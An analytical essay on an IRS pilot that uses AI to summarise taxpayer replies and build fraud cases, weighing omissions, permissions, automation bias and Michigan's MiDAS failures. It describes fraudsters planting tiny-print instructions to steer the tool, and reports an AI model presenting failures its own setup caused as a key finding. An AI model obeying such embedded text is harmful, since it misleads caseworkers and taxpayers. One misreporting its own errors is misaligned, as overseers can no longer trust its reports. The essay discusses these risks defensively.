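Organizing correspondence, reading pages and summarizing them do not require an agent. Ordinary code could call a language model in a fixed sequence, once to label the pages, once to extract the details and once to write the summary. According to GAO, in June 2025 the IRS already had 18 AI uses in a category that covers transcription, translation and systematic document review, though only three were in operation.

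Clifford's phrase "build a case" is less clear. If he meant putting the reply, the return and the wage statements into one file, a fixed sequence of steps can do that too. If he meant working out what else the employee will need and finding it, that calls for an agent, because what the employee needs depends on what the taxpayer wrote.

The argument for using an agent is that replies vary widely, and an agent can handle situations that nobody listed in advance. People divorce, change their names, answer the wrong notice, or send a photograph of a lease with the date covered. Programmers can write a rule for each situation, but the rules multiply and each new one can interfere with the others.

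That flexibility makes an agent harder to test. IRS policy warns employees that a language model may give different responses to the same prompt. When a tool follows a fixed sequence of steps, this mostly affects what the model extracts and how it words the summary. An agent can also look up different records, so two taxpayers who send the same papers could end up with case files built on different evidence. Testers have to run the agent many times on the same cases to find out how often this happens, and the IRS has fewer people to do it. Its research and analytics group told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time.

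The two designs can also work together. A fixed sequence could handle ordinary replies and send only the unusual ones to an agent. The IRS's planned mail router suggests another combination. According to Treasury's inventory, that tool could route each item itself or "generate routing logic dictionaries", which appear to be sets of rules for other software to follow. Similarly, an AI system could draft rules for sorting replies, and the IRS could check them once and then run them as a script that treats every taxpayer alike.

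Adarryl Roberts, chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military, said in GovCIO Media's *Beyond Automation* that his agency defines the problem first and then asks where agentic AI applies and where automation does. This is a sensible order for such decisions. For the tasks Clifford listed, a fixed sequence would probably be enough in most cases, and an agent would be worth its extra cost only if cases like Marcus's are common. The IRS has not published figures on how common they are.

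### What the tool may touch

An agent's permissions matter at least as much as its intelligence. They determine what it can do with a wrong conclusion.

With read-only access, the agent can read Marcus's pages and look up IRS records but cannot change anything. This is enough for the reconstruction above, but it still carries a privacy risk. An agent that is free to search might open the tax records of Hillside's owner when it needs only the payroll returns. IRS policy requires AI systems to keep an audit trail of all access to taxpayer data, so someone could discover the search afterwards.

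The taxpayer's documents pose another risk, because language models sometimes treat text inside a document as an instruction. A fraudster could add a line in tiny print telling the software to describe every document as genuine. If the agent can only read, the damage is limited to a misleading case file, which an employee might still catch.

If the agent were allowed to draft letters, it could prepare a request for Marcus's last pay stub. This would save an employee some typing and could make the request more specific than a standard notice. The main danger is that a busy employee might send a draft without reading it properly. The IRS already uses AI to rewrite tax notices in plainer language, and NTU reports that an official reviews the text before it goes out. IRS policy forbids employees from using AI to generate letters to taxpayers "without appropriate validation".

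An agent allowed to send letters could write to Marcus the day the IRS scanned his reply. Otherwise he waits until an employee opens his case, so this permission might save him more time than the summary does. But a letter can set a deadline or frighten someone into paying, and a fault in the agent could produce thousands of wrong letters before anyone complained. IRS policy also bars the use of AI output in government business without "direct human review", which seems to rule out letters that no employee has read.

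Changes to an account range from trivial to irreversible. Recording that Marcus has replied could stop the next automatic notice, but an employee can easily undo that entry. Releasing his refund is riskier because the IRS may never recover money it pays to a thief. If the tool can release refunds, the fraudster's tiny print could lead to a payment. Clifford's assurance that people will make the judgments appears to rule out letting the tool release or refuse refunds, but not letting it make minor updates.

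Developers can tell an agent not to do something, or they can withhold the access it would need to do it. Only withholding access works when the agent ignores its instructions. For example, a tool for reading tax correspondence does not need the open internet, so the IRS could withhold internet access.

The IRS could also give the pilot's agent a login that lets it read only certain records and not send or change anything. Common federal standards for such limits are still in early development. The National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative in February 2026 to make agents more secure and better able to work together, according to FedTech (2026).

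### Other agents at the IRS

Salesforce is supplying Agentforce agents to Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate and Appeals. Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, told Axios that the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money. This fits Clifford's plan, but an agent could stay within these limits and still send letters, close inquiries or change an address. Tatum was speaking for the vendor, and the IRS has not published the permissions it actually gave the software.

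Gizmodo's *DOGE Laid Off the Humans. Now the IRS Is Deploying AI Agents* objected that people who turn to the Taxpayer Advocate or to Appeals would rather talk to a person. But the tasks Tatum named, summarizing cases and searching, suggest that the software is for employees rather than the public. Rob Fitzpatrick, a senior technology lawyer in Chief Counsel, told Axios that he resisted AI at first but now wants it so that his office can compete with private law firms. Trying it there is less risky than in fraud casework, because if a summary misstates a document in one of his cases, the other side's lawyers have every reason to point it out, whereas Marcus probably has no lawyer and may never see the summary.

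Treasury's inventory lists a very different planned agent, the "IRS IaaP Accelerator", for checking the IRS's cloud code. It uses several AI "personas", including an architect, an engineer and a security specialist, and would report the failures it finds for employees to review. The inventory entry also mentions "bounded decisions", with people accountable at every level, so the Accelerator may have more discretion than Clifford wants for his tool. Its work is easier to check, though, because an engineer can often test whether a fault in the code is real, whereas no test can establish from a photocopy whether Hillside paid Marcus.

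The inventory does not label Agentforce as agentic. The IRS may have withheld the tool, classified it as something else, or reported it together with other common commercial software. The inventory is also unreliable for tools that build cases. IRS officials said the agency had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases, but GAO found them missing from the IRS's internal inventory.

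By early December 2026, neither the IRS nor Salesforce appeared to have published results from Agentforce in the three offices. There was also no public sign that the Accelerator had moved beyond "pre-deployment". Under IRS policy, that stage begins once officials have approved a documented purpose and set aside resources, so the Accelerator may have been little more than a funded plan when Treasury listed it.

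The IRS has struggled to evaluate even its chatbots, which are simpler and have served the public for years. TIGTA found that the agency's data on their performance are too unreliable to show whether they work well, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

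## Whether reading replies and building a case is rote work

Clifford's plan assumes that the IRS can give part of a fraud case to software without giving it any of the decision. He did not spell out an argument for this, but his remarks to Bracken imply one:

1. Organizing a taxpayer's correspondence, reading and summarizing the reply, and building a case are clerical tasks.
2. Clerical tasks do not shape the outcome of a case.
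3. Therefore, the IRS can hand these tasks to AI and leave the judgment entirely to its employees.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because a clerk with no authority to decide anything may still determine what the decision-maker sees.

### Clerks make mistakes too

The best defense of the tool compares it with the employees who do this work now, not with a perfect reader. Overworked people lose pages, misfile them and skim attachments after dozens of cases in a day. Software that went through every page could serve taxpayers better even if it also made mistakes.

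Research on other professions gives this some support. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes on medical consultations with transcripts of those consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The worse of the two collections averaged 10.7 per note, and missing facts were the most common kind. The standard was strict, since a good short note deliberately omits some facts.

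In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators scored a human expert's summaries lower than those of every AI model. One comment on the human work was "too brief and missing essential evidence". The expert may have put in less effort because the task was only an exercise. Neither study involved tax officials, so neither measures how often IRS employees overlook a page.

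But this defense contradicts the second premise. If it matters that a clerk skims the fourth attachment, then clerical work affects outcomes, and the claim is now that AI would do the work better. That may well be true, but the IRS can find out only by comparing the tool's errors with its employees' errors on the same cases.

The pattern of errors matters as well as the number. Different clerks overlook different things, so their mistakes are more or less random, whereas one model reading every reply could make the same mistake every time. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which tested models on cancer research papers, found that different models tended to omit the same information. If the IRS's tool gave too little weight to handwritten letters, for example, it would disadvantage every taxpayer whose landlord wrote one.

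### Where sorting ends and selection begins

For this argument, a task is rote if a supervisor could check the result without knowing what the case is about. Putting letters in date order is rote by this definition, but summarizing them is not, because checking whether a summary has kept the right facts requires knowing what the employee has to decide.

Which facts in a lease are useful depends on the case. An identity check probably needs the taxpayer's name and address, while an audit over a credit for a child may need the fact that the lease lists the child as living there. An accurate summary written for the first case could be useless in the second.

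The table below ranks the work Clifford described from most to least rote. He did not break it down this finely, so some of the steps are inferences.

| Task | What the software has to settle | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the reply to a case | Whose reply it is | The taxpayer appears not to have answered |
| Put the pages in order | The date of each page | Little, if every page is still there |
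| Copy names, dates and amounts | Which characters are on the page | A misread digit creates a false mismatch |
| Label each document | What kind of document it is | The employee overlooks a mislabeled page |
| Summarize the reply | Which facts matter | The decisive fact is missing |
| Build the case | Which other records matter, and how they fit together | The case file supports only one explanation |
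| Hand the case over | Whether the evidence is sufficient | The employee decides too early |

The ranking doesn't match how much harm an error can do. Attaching a reply to the right case is among the most rote office tasks, yet an error there can lose the taxpayer's whole reply. So the second premise fails even for the simplest task on the list. Rote tasks do have the advantage of a right answer, so the IRS can sample a thousand replies, count how many the tool attached to the wrong case, and fix the fault.

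Summarizing has no correct answer unless someone first decides which facts count. Fox and colleagues saw this when they had two AI models grade the importance of the same medical details. The models' agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written grading rules, agreement rose to 0.662, but the second test used a different pair of models and more details, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

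IRS specialists could likewise write down which facts a summary must contain for each kind of case, such as the date of a move or the name of anyone other than the taxpayer who vouches for a fact. People would then choose many of the facts in advance, and auditors could examine those choices. The model would still have to choose which facts to include when a taxpayer sent something the rules did not cover.

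### An accurate summary that loses the case

In Contestability, Kerry Thornhill gave a hypothetical example of how selection can go wrong. The IRS is holding a taxpayer's return for an identity check. She writes back to explain that she moved in March, enclosing her lease, a utility bill and an employer's letter. The tool condenses this to "address documents provided". An employee working through a queue reads the summary and keeps the hold. The IRS then tells the taxpayer that her response did not resolve the concern.

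Nothing in the summary is false, since she did provide address documents. But the employer's letter is not really an address document, and it may be the most useful page she sent, because it comes from someone else and could connect her to the wages on the return. The summary also omits the date of her move, which could explain why the IRS has a different address for her.

With those two facts, the employee might have released the return, asked her one more question, or kept the hold if, for example, the letter looked forged. A human formally made the judgment, as Clifford promised, but the tool had already removed some of the evidence, and the taxpayer had no way to know.

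A tired clerk could have written the same three words. Thornhill offered the example as an illustration, not as evidence about the pilot. How often something similar would happen depends on how often AI summaries leave out important facts.

### How much AI summaries leave out

The closest government parallel is a 2024 trial by the UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims. The trial tested a tool that used a large language model to summarize transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and withdrew the 9% they found were inaccurate or had missing information.

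With the remaining summaries, decision-makers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, and a sample of their decisions was about as good as those of a comparison group. These results are encouraging for Clifford, but they are little evidence of how bad summaries affect decisions, because the specialists had already removed the ones they judged defective. An agency that stopped checking every summary would be using a different system from the one the Home Office tested. Only 42% of the 26 survey respondents thought the tool gave them the right amount of information.

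British ministers have made much the same argument as Clifford. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office keeps flawed summaries away from caseworkers. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, answered for the government that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that "it is an aid to case working". The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, objects that summarizing a case necessarily means selecting some details and omitting others, and that the Home Office has not shown how the 9% error rate varied with nationality, language or the complexity of the case. A legal opinion covered by EIN, a British immigration law website, warned that the asylum tools may "filter out" crucial information.

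*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) measured omissions more precisely. The study had 12 AI models summarize 100 civil rights cases and compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3% of the details in the experts' summaries. Of the details it gave, 66.6% matched the experts' summaries. The rest were not all invented, because true details that the experts had left out also counted as mismatches.

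The models did well on simple items like filing dates and badly on rare ones like settlements. This is worrying for casework, because an unusual document may explain why an honest return looked suspicious.

There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to the IRS. The models date from 2025, and current ones are considerably more capable. The court cases were also much longer than most taxpayers' replies, and scores generally fell as cases grew longer. But length was not the only problem, since even on the shortest cases, at very roughly 24,000 words each, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines the two percentages.

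By mid-2026, newer models had narrowed the gap with human summary writers but not closed it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models released around the start of the year, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of material, one of them European Union legal texts. Readers who did not know who had written each summary preferred the human one in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the material. They rated human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent.

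That combination could mislead a busy employee, because a reader can't tell from a smooth summary that something is missing. But the human summaries in such collections often come from professionals who had time to write well. Dou's legal experts spent one to four hours on each. An IRS employee with a long queue doesn't have that much time, so the tool could write worse summaries than those professionals and still improve on current practice.

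Medicine has the most evidence from tools already in use. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI "scribes", which write up consultations for doctors. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in those audits. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes omissions as the most common failure in AI summaries of patients' records.

More capable models do not always omit less. In the cancer research test, Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted the least. This may be because stronger models condense text more freely, but the test did not establish that.

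### Finding what matters in a larger file

Summarizing one reply is easier than building a case from several sources, and the best recent models still have trouble with the harder task. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, tested six of them on tasks from its own work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

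*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models. Astra set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. A case-building agent would make a similar mistake if it failed to open one of a taxpayer's files and recorded that the taxpayer had sent no proof.

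Epoch's tasks are research, design and analysis, which differ a good deal from reading letters about a tax return. The results also partly support Clifford, because the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgment. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This suggests that the IRS could safely automate the work at the top of the table above well before the work at the bottom.

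Another test more closely resembled assembling a case file. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave models projects that drew on thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

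A taxpayer's case usually involves far fewer files, so the IRS should expect much better results than 3%. But if "build a case" covers more than collecting documents, it requires combining sources, such as connecting a move in March with an old address in IRS records.

### Inventions and changes of emphasis

Models seem to invent facts less often than they omit them, at least when the models are strong and the text is short. In the cancer research test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 invented nothing in 75 answers and did not distort the papers.

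Tools in daily use have done worse. Fox and colleagues examined 565 notes by three commercial medical scribes and found that 31.3% had at least one verified failure. Two of the three products recorded what patients reported as findings from a physical examination in notes on telephone consultations, where no such examination could have taken place.

The same change could easily happen in a tax case. A taxpayer writes, "My landlord can confirm that I live here," and in the summary this becomes "landlord confirms residence". An employee would reasonably give the second version more weight, although the landlord has not confirmed anything.

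A summary's emphasis can also shift with facts that should not matter. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), which examines AI in policing, warns that summaries may stress different things depending on the subject's gender, as other researchers have found with health care records. The IRS could test for this by giving the tool the same reply many times, changing only the taxpayer's name, and comparing the summaries.

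### When the sender may be a fraudster

Research on summaries mostly assumes that the source document is genuine. In fraud casework, some documents come from thieves and may be forged. Generative AI has made forgery easier, because someone with no design skills can now produce a convincing pay stub or lease in minutes.

Even an accurate summary of a forged document can help the forger, because it leaves out how the page looks. An employee who sees the original may notice a blurred logo or a number in a different typeface, but text on a screen looks equally trustworthy whatever its source. A careless summary can also present what a document says as fact, changing "The enclosed stub lists $18,500 in wages" to "The taxpayer earned $18,500."

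A document's appearance is becoming a poor guide to whether it is genuine, however. Good forgeries have no visible flaws, while real taxpayers often send crooked photographs of crumpled leases or receipts that small landlords wrote by hand. If the tool marked such pages as suspicious, it would be judging authenticity, which is far from clerical work. It would probably also burden honest people, who make up about half of those the identity theft filters select.

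Independent information is more reliable. An employer's wage record can confirm or contradict even a well-made pay stub. States hold wage records of their own, which is one reason to take seriously Clifford's wish, reported by Bracken, for more data sharing with state and local governments. Software could also compare documents across cases and detect that 50 unrelated taxpayers had sent the same lease with different names on it, which a single employee would be unlikely to see. Clifford gave no sign that the pilot includes such comparisons, but they would be an advantage of having software read every reply.

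Fraudsters can also include text meant to steer the model, which is a risk even if the tool can only read. The text could cause the summary to leave out a contradiction that would have made the employee suspicious.

The IRS cannot solve this by deleting everything in a reply that looks like an instruction, because honest taxpayers give instructions too. A taxpayer may write, "Please disregard my first letter, I gave the wrong date," and that sentence could settle the case. The tool has to report it as something the taxpayer wrote, without obeying it or leaving it out. Current language models do not do this reliably enough to be the IRS's only safeguard.

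### Lists, citations and second readers

The simplest protection against omissions is a list of every document the taxpayer sent, with the number of pages in each. In Thornhill's example, such a list would have shown an employer's letter that did not fit the summary. Making the list is close to rote, so the IRS could check it by counting. The list protects against losing a whole document, but not a fact within one, such as the date of the move in the taxpayer's own letter.

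Models find more of the facts when they work through documents in pieces. When Dou and colleagues had models read court cases this way and fill in the checklist as they went, the share of the experts' details they found was an average of 28 percentage points higher than in the top models' ordinary summaries. The gain depends on a good checklist, and the experts' summaries in that study usually contained some facts that the checklist did not cover.

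An employee can check a summary quickly if each sentence cites a page. The Home Office left such citations out of its pilot to keep the tool simple, and some users said this was why the tool saved them little time.

But a citation does not always support the sentence it follows. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 medical questions and required them to back every claim with an exact quotation from official guidelines. The best models fully supported between 72% and 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%.

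Most of the claims that fell short were not made up. The quotations usually supported part of the claim, and when the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. For a tax case, this suggests linking each statement to the whole page instead of a short extract, which is practical for a six-page reply.

Citations cannot directly reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no citation. The tool could, however, list the pages that the summary doesn't cite, and an employee could look at those first. In the example above, the employer's letter would probably have been on that list.

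A second AI model could also check the first one's work, but it is much better at detecting added or altered facts than missing ones. Fox and colleagues made flawed copies of accurate medical notes by removing, adding or altering a fact, then had AI checkers assess the notes against the transcripts. Depending on the design, the checkers rated the flawed copy below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact had been removed, they did so in 50% to 63% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

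*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) gives a plausible reason: an omission leaves no text in the summary for a checker to inspect. The best results in Fox's experiment came from reversing the procedure, so that the checker listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the accurate ones.

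Suppose the IRS used a checker that good on 1,000 summaries, of which 100 had an important omission. It would catch about 37 of those 100, miss 63, and wrongly flag 56 of the 900 sound summaries. This would help if employees would otherwise catch nothing, but they should still read the taxpayer's pages.

Some automated checks also miss unsupported statements. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), unsupported claims were the most common problem that human reviewers found in AI summaries of clinical trials, yet scores from a standard automated check were almost unrelated to the reviewers' findings. In fraud cases, a second model that reads the same pages is also exposed to the same manipulative text. A checker built on a different model might resist text that fooled the first, but the IRS would have to test this.

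Specialized checkers may do better. The one that Lin and colleagues built takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. It was trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before AI tools became common, and it predicts which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would have included. The IRS could train a similar checker on its years of old case files. But if overworked employees routinely ignored some kind of document, a checker trained on their files would leave it out too.

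All these checks work best as a guide for a person who can open the originals. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes this approach with sworn testimony. It assumes that some invented details are unavoidable and focuses on showing the checker where a summary may be unsupported or incomplete.

Of these safeguards, only access to the originals lets an employee discover every kind of error described here, although employees may not read them. Access does not have to cancel out the time saved. Asylum decision-makers kept their full transcripts and still saved 23 minutes per case, but those transcripts were long. An employee could read a reply of four or five pages in roughly the time it takes to check a summary against it, so the IRS might gain more by using the tool to sort pages and find matching records, while leaving short replies for people to read.

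## What it takes for an employee to make the decision

Clifford promised Bracken that humans would still make the judgments, but he did not describe what the employee does once the case file arrives. An employee who has the taxpayer's own pages could study them for half an hour, or could read only the summary, notice nothing odd and click a button.

An employee actually makes the decision, rather than just approving a finished file, if they see the evidence, have time to consider it, know enough to evaluate it, and have the authority to disagree with the file. Over many cases, employees should also sometimes use that authority.

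### Deciding a case and approving a file

Suppose the tool summarizes a reply from Marcus, whose former employer closed without reporting his wages, and the summary ends with "Hillside wages not fully documented". An employee who only approves the file reads that line, agrees that a pay stub is missing, and keeps the hold on his refund. To decide the case herself, she would have to open the bank statements, find the deposit of 27 June, and ask how likely it is that someone with an invented job would have such a deposit. She might still keep the hold, and IRS records could then look the same as if she had only approved the file.

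To have authority in practice, the employee must be able to release the refund, ask Marcus for the last stub, look up a record the tool did not check, or send the file back. If agreeing with the tool takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature, employees will probably disagree less often than they should.

The IRS can easily count how often employees overrule the tool, but the count is hard to interpret. If employees never overrule it, either the tool's files are all sound or nobody is checking them.

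The IRS defines judgment in *Uses of Section 1204 Statistics* (2022), a manual chapter on how managers may use enforcement statistics. Under that definition, employees exercise judgment when they decide whether or how to enforce the tax law, and reasonable people could reach different results in the same kind of case. Deciding whether a refund is questionable counts because the employee has to analyze both the law and the taxpayer's circumstances. Sorting, coding and data entry don't count, and neither does applying a mandatory rule that needs no interpretation.

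This supports Clifford's view that fraud cases need human judgment. But if the tool settles every point on which reasonable people might disagree, and the employee only confirms the result, the employee is doing something closer to what the IRS calls processing.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. People may act on wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from aviation and monitoring work. Overlooking problems is the greater danger in the pilot, because when the tool misses one, the employee has no advice to question. The recent experiments, however, mostly measure how often people follow wrong advice.

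*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Both groups received advice from an AI system. In the public sample, 9.0% followed incorrect advice, compared with 3.9% of the cadets. Training may explain some of the difference, although cadets also differ from the public in age and education. The experiment did not test whether people notice what an AI system leaves out.

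Even experts can abandon a right answer after seeing an AI system's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the figure was above 25% to match the system's. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

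The 560 assessments include those in which the AI system was right, so the 93% is not the share of its errors that experts catch. For the pilot, the IRS needs to know how many of the defective files employees notice, and these studies don't provide that figure.

In an experiment described in the safety report, 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI.

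The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging for Clifford. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the few studies of such experts that did find bias found much weaker evidence of it. IRS employees reviewing tax cases are more like these experts than like the online workers, as long as their working conditions don't also reward speed.

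### A court with four minutes per case

Review can fail even when no AI is involved. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, a court can grant a default judgment, and the company wins without a trial. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend an average of four minutes checking each of these cases against more than a dozen requirements.

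The study audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. A major defect should have prevented the judgment in 4% of them, and the court should have reduced the amount in another 10%. Six of 92 randomly sampled requests had a major defect, but the court rejected none on the grounds the audit covered. Lack of time was the most obvious problem for the court's reviewers, who had the knowledge, the authority and the original documents.

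Worledge and colleagues then built an AI assistant and tested it with 66 law students, who were randomly assigned to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, and they were 25.9% faster. Students with the assistant accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. On six of the seven requirements, they were also more accurate than the assistant alone.

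This assistant answered specific legal questions, such as whether the papers proved the date of the last payment, instead of writing a summary. It linked each answer to a quotation in the original file. The students had 80 minutes of training beforehand and had to record their own answer every time.

The design worked best where checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. A payment date may take minutes to find in an average case of 55 pages, but only seconds to confirm once the assistant has highlighted the line. An IRS employee could check the amount on a pay stub in the same way. Omissions can't be checked this way because there is no line to highlight.

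Summaries may be the wrong format for this kind of help. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone made them neither faster nor better. The Home Office's summaries did save time, but the documents were much longer than most taxpayers' replies.

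The Los Angeles results are limited because the students were new to this work and had more time than court staff. Both groups also used a checklist, which may itself have helped them. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to stop the judgment. Students with the assistant rejected nine of those and students without it rejected eight, so the assistant's benefit in the most serious cases is uncertain.

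### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, the Michigan agency that pays unemployment benefits began using a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud. According to the University of Michigan Ford School (2024), the state hoped to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue.

MiDAS decided most of its cases without human review. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the process, drawing on court documents and interviews with lawyers. The system searched employers' and claimants' records and flagged people for possible fraud. It sent them a questionnaire through an online mailbox that they may have had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to answer. Then it sent a letter charging them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The penalty for fraud was 400%, set by state law according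 to the Associated Press (2017). Some of the cases dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology, so people may have had to account for weeks of work from many years earlier.

One particularly bad method the agency used was to take the wages employers reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other seven weeks and truthfully reports no wages. Her pay averages $500 a week over the quarter, so she seems to have hidden $500 in every week she claimed.

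The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Its first review of the old cases became public in December 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the agency had re-examined 22,427 findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Michigan congressman Sander Levin called for a review of all the automated cases. In January 2017, a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money in these cases unless employees had reviewed each one, the Associated Press (2017) reported. A new state law also required human verification before the agency could find that someone had committed fraud.

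The agency later published results for cases in which employees had played some part. The error rates that news reports often give, 93% for the computer alone and 44% with human involvement, come from different reviews.

| Review | Computer alone: findings reversed | With some staff involvement: findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 93% of 22,427 | Not covered |
| May 2017 (interim) | Not covered | 47.5% of 14,454 |
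| August 2017 (final) | 85% of 40,195 | 44% of 22,589 |

The fairest comparison is between 85% and 44%, because both figures come from the final review, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Together they amount to about 44,000 reversed findings. The review left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases, the mistake was the accusation and the resulting penalty. The Ford School reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that there was a $20 million settlement.

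The error rate was still very high in cases where employees were involved. These figures don't prove that employees halved it, since the cases the computer referred to an investigator may have differed from the start from those it closed on the information it had.

The reasons for the reversals help explain why. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports interim results for cases with staff involvement. Averaged wages were involved in 72% of the reversals, where employees had apparently used a faulty method without questioning it. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant during the review and learned something new. In 7.5%, the agency already had the decisive information on file, but it had arrived after the decision. These employees may have had the authority to disagree, but they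 often lacked the evidence or accepted a faulty way of interpreting it.

Under Clifford's plan, unlike under MiDAS, an employee would decide every case. The tool would also read what people send in, whereas MiDAS often acted when people had not replied. A tool that matched late replies to open cases could even prevent some errors like Michigan's. The IRS's identity checks also delay a refund rather than impose a 400% penalty.

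Under the IRS's plan, a computer still raises the suspicion and prepares the material before a person decides, as in the Michigan cases that went to an investigator. A consistent error in the IRS's tool could therefore spread through thousands of decisions, as the averaging of wages did in Michigan. The tool also has no reply to process when honest people never receive the IRS's letter.

### What the catch rate changes

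The number of cases that employees decide without decisive information depends on how often the tool omits it and how often they notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool prepares 100,000 cases and omits something decisive from 3% of its summaries. If employees catch half of those 3,000 omissions, they decide the other 1,500 cases on defective summaries.

The number of undetected omissions is the number of cases, times the omission rate, times the share of omissions that employees miss. The table applies this formula to 100,000 cases.

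| Omissions that employees catch | 1% of summaries defective | 3% defective | 6% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 25% | 750 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 75% | 250 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 100 | 300 | 600 |

Raising the catch rate from 50% to 75% has the same effect as halving the omission rate. Not every defective file leads to a wrong decision, since the employee may reach the right answer for other reasons.

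The omission rate may also affect the catch rate. An employee who handles 20 cases a day would meet a decisive omission about every other day if 3% of summaries had one, but only about once a week at 1%. People who rarely find a mistake may stop looking. If the omission rate fell to 1% and the catch rate dropped from 50% to 10%, employees would decide 900 cases on a defective file. That is fewer than 1,500, but well above the 500 the IRS would expect if it assumed employees stayed as alert as before.

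If employees working without the tool now overlook something decisive in 2% of cases, that is 2,000 cases in 100,000. A tool that omits something decisive in 3% of cases would reduce that number only if employees caught more than a third of its omissions.

The IRS could measure how often employees catch omissions by taking closed cases, removing a decisive fact from some of the summaries, and counting how many of the missing facts employees notice.

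### Where the saved time goes

Preparing cases with AI could improve human judgment as well as speed. An employee who doesn't have to spend the morning matching pages to cases has more attention left to judge whether a lease is believable or a story makes sense. The law students in the Los Angeles experiment became both faster and more accurate, so the IRS may not have to choose between speed and accuracy.

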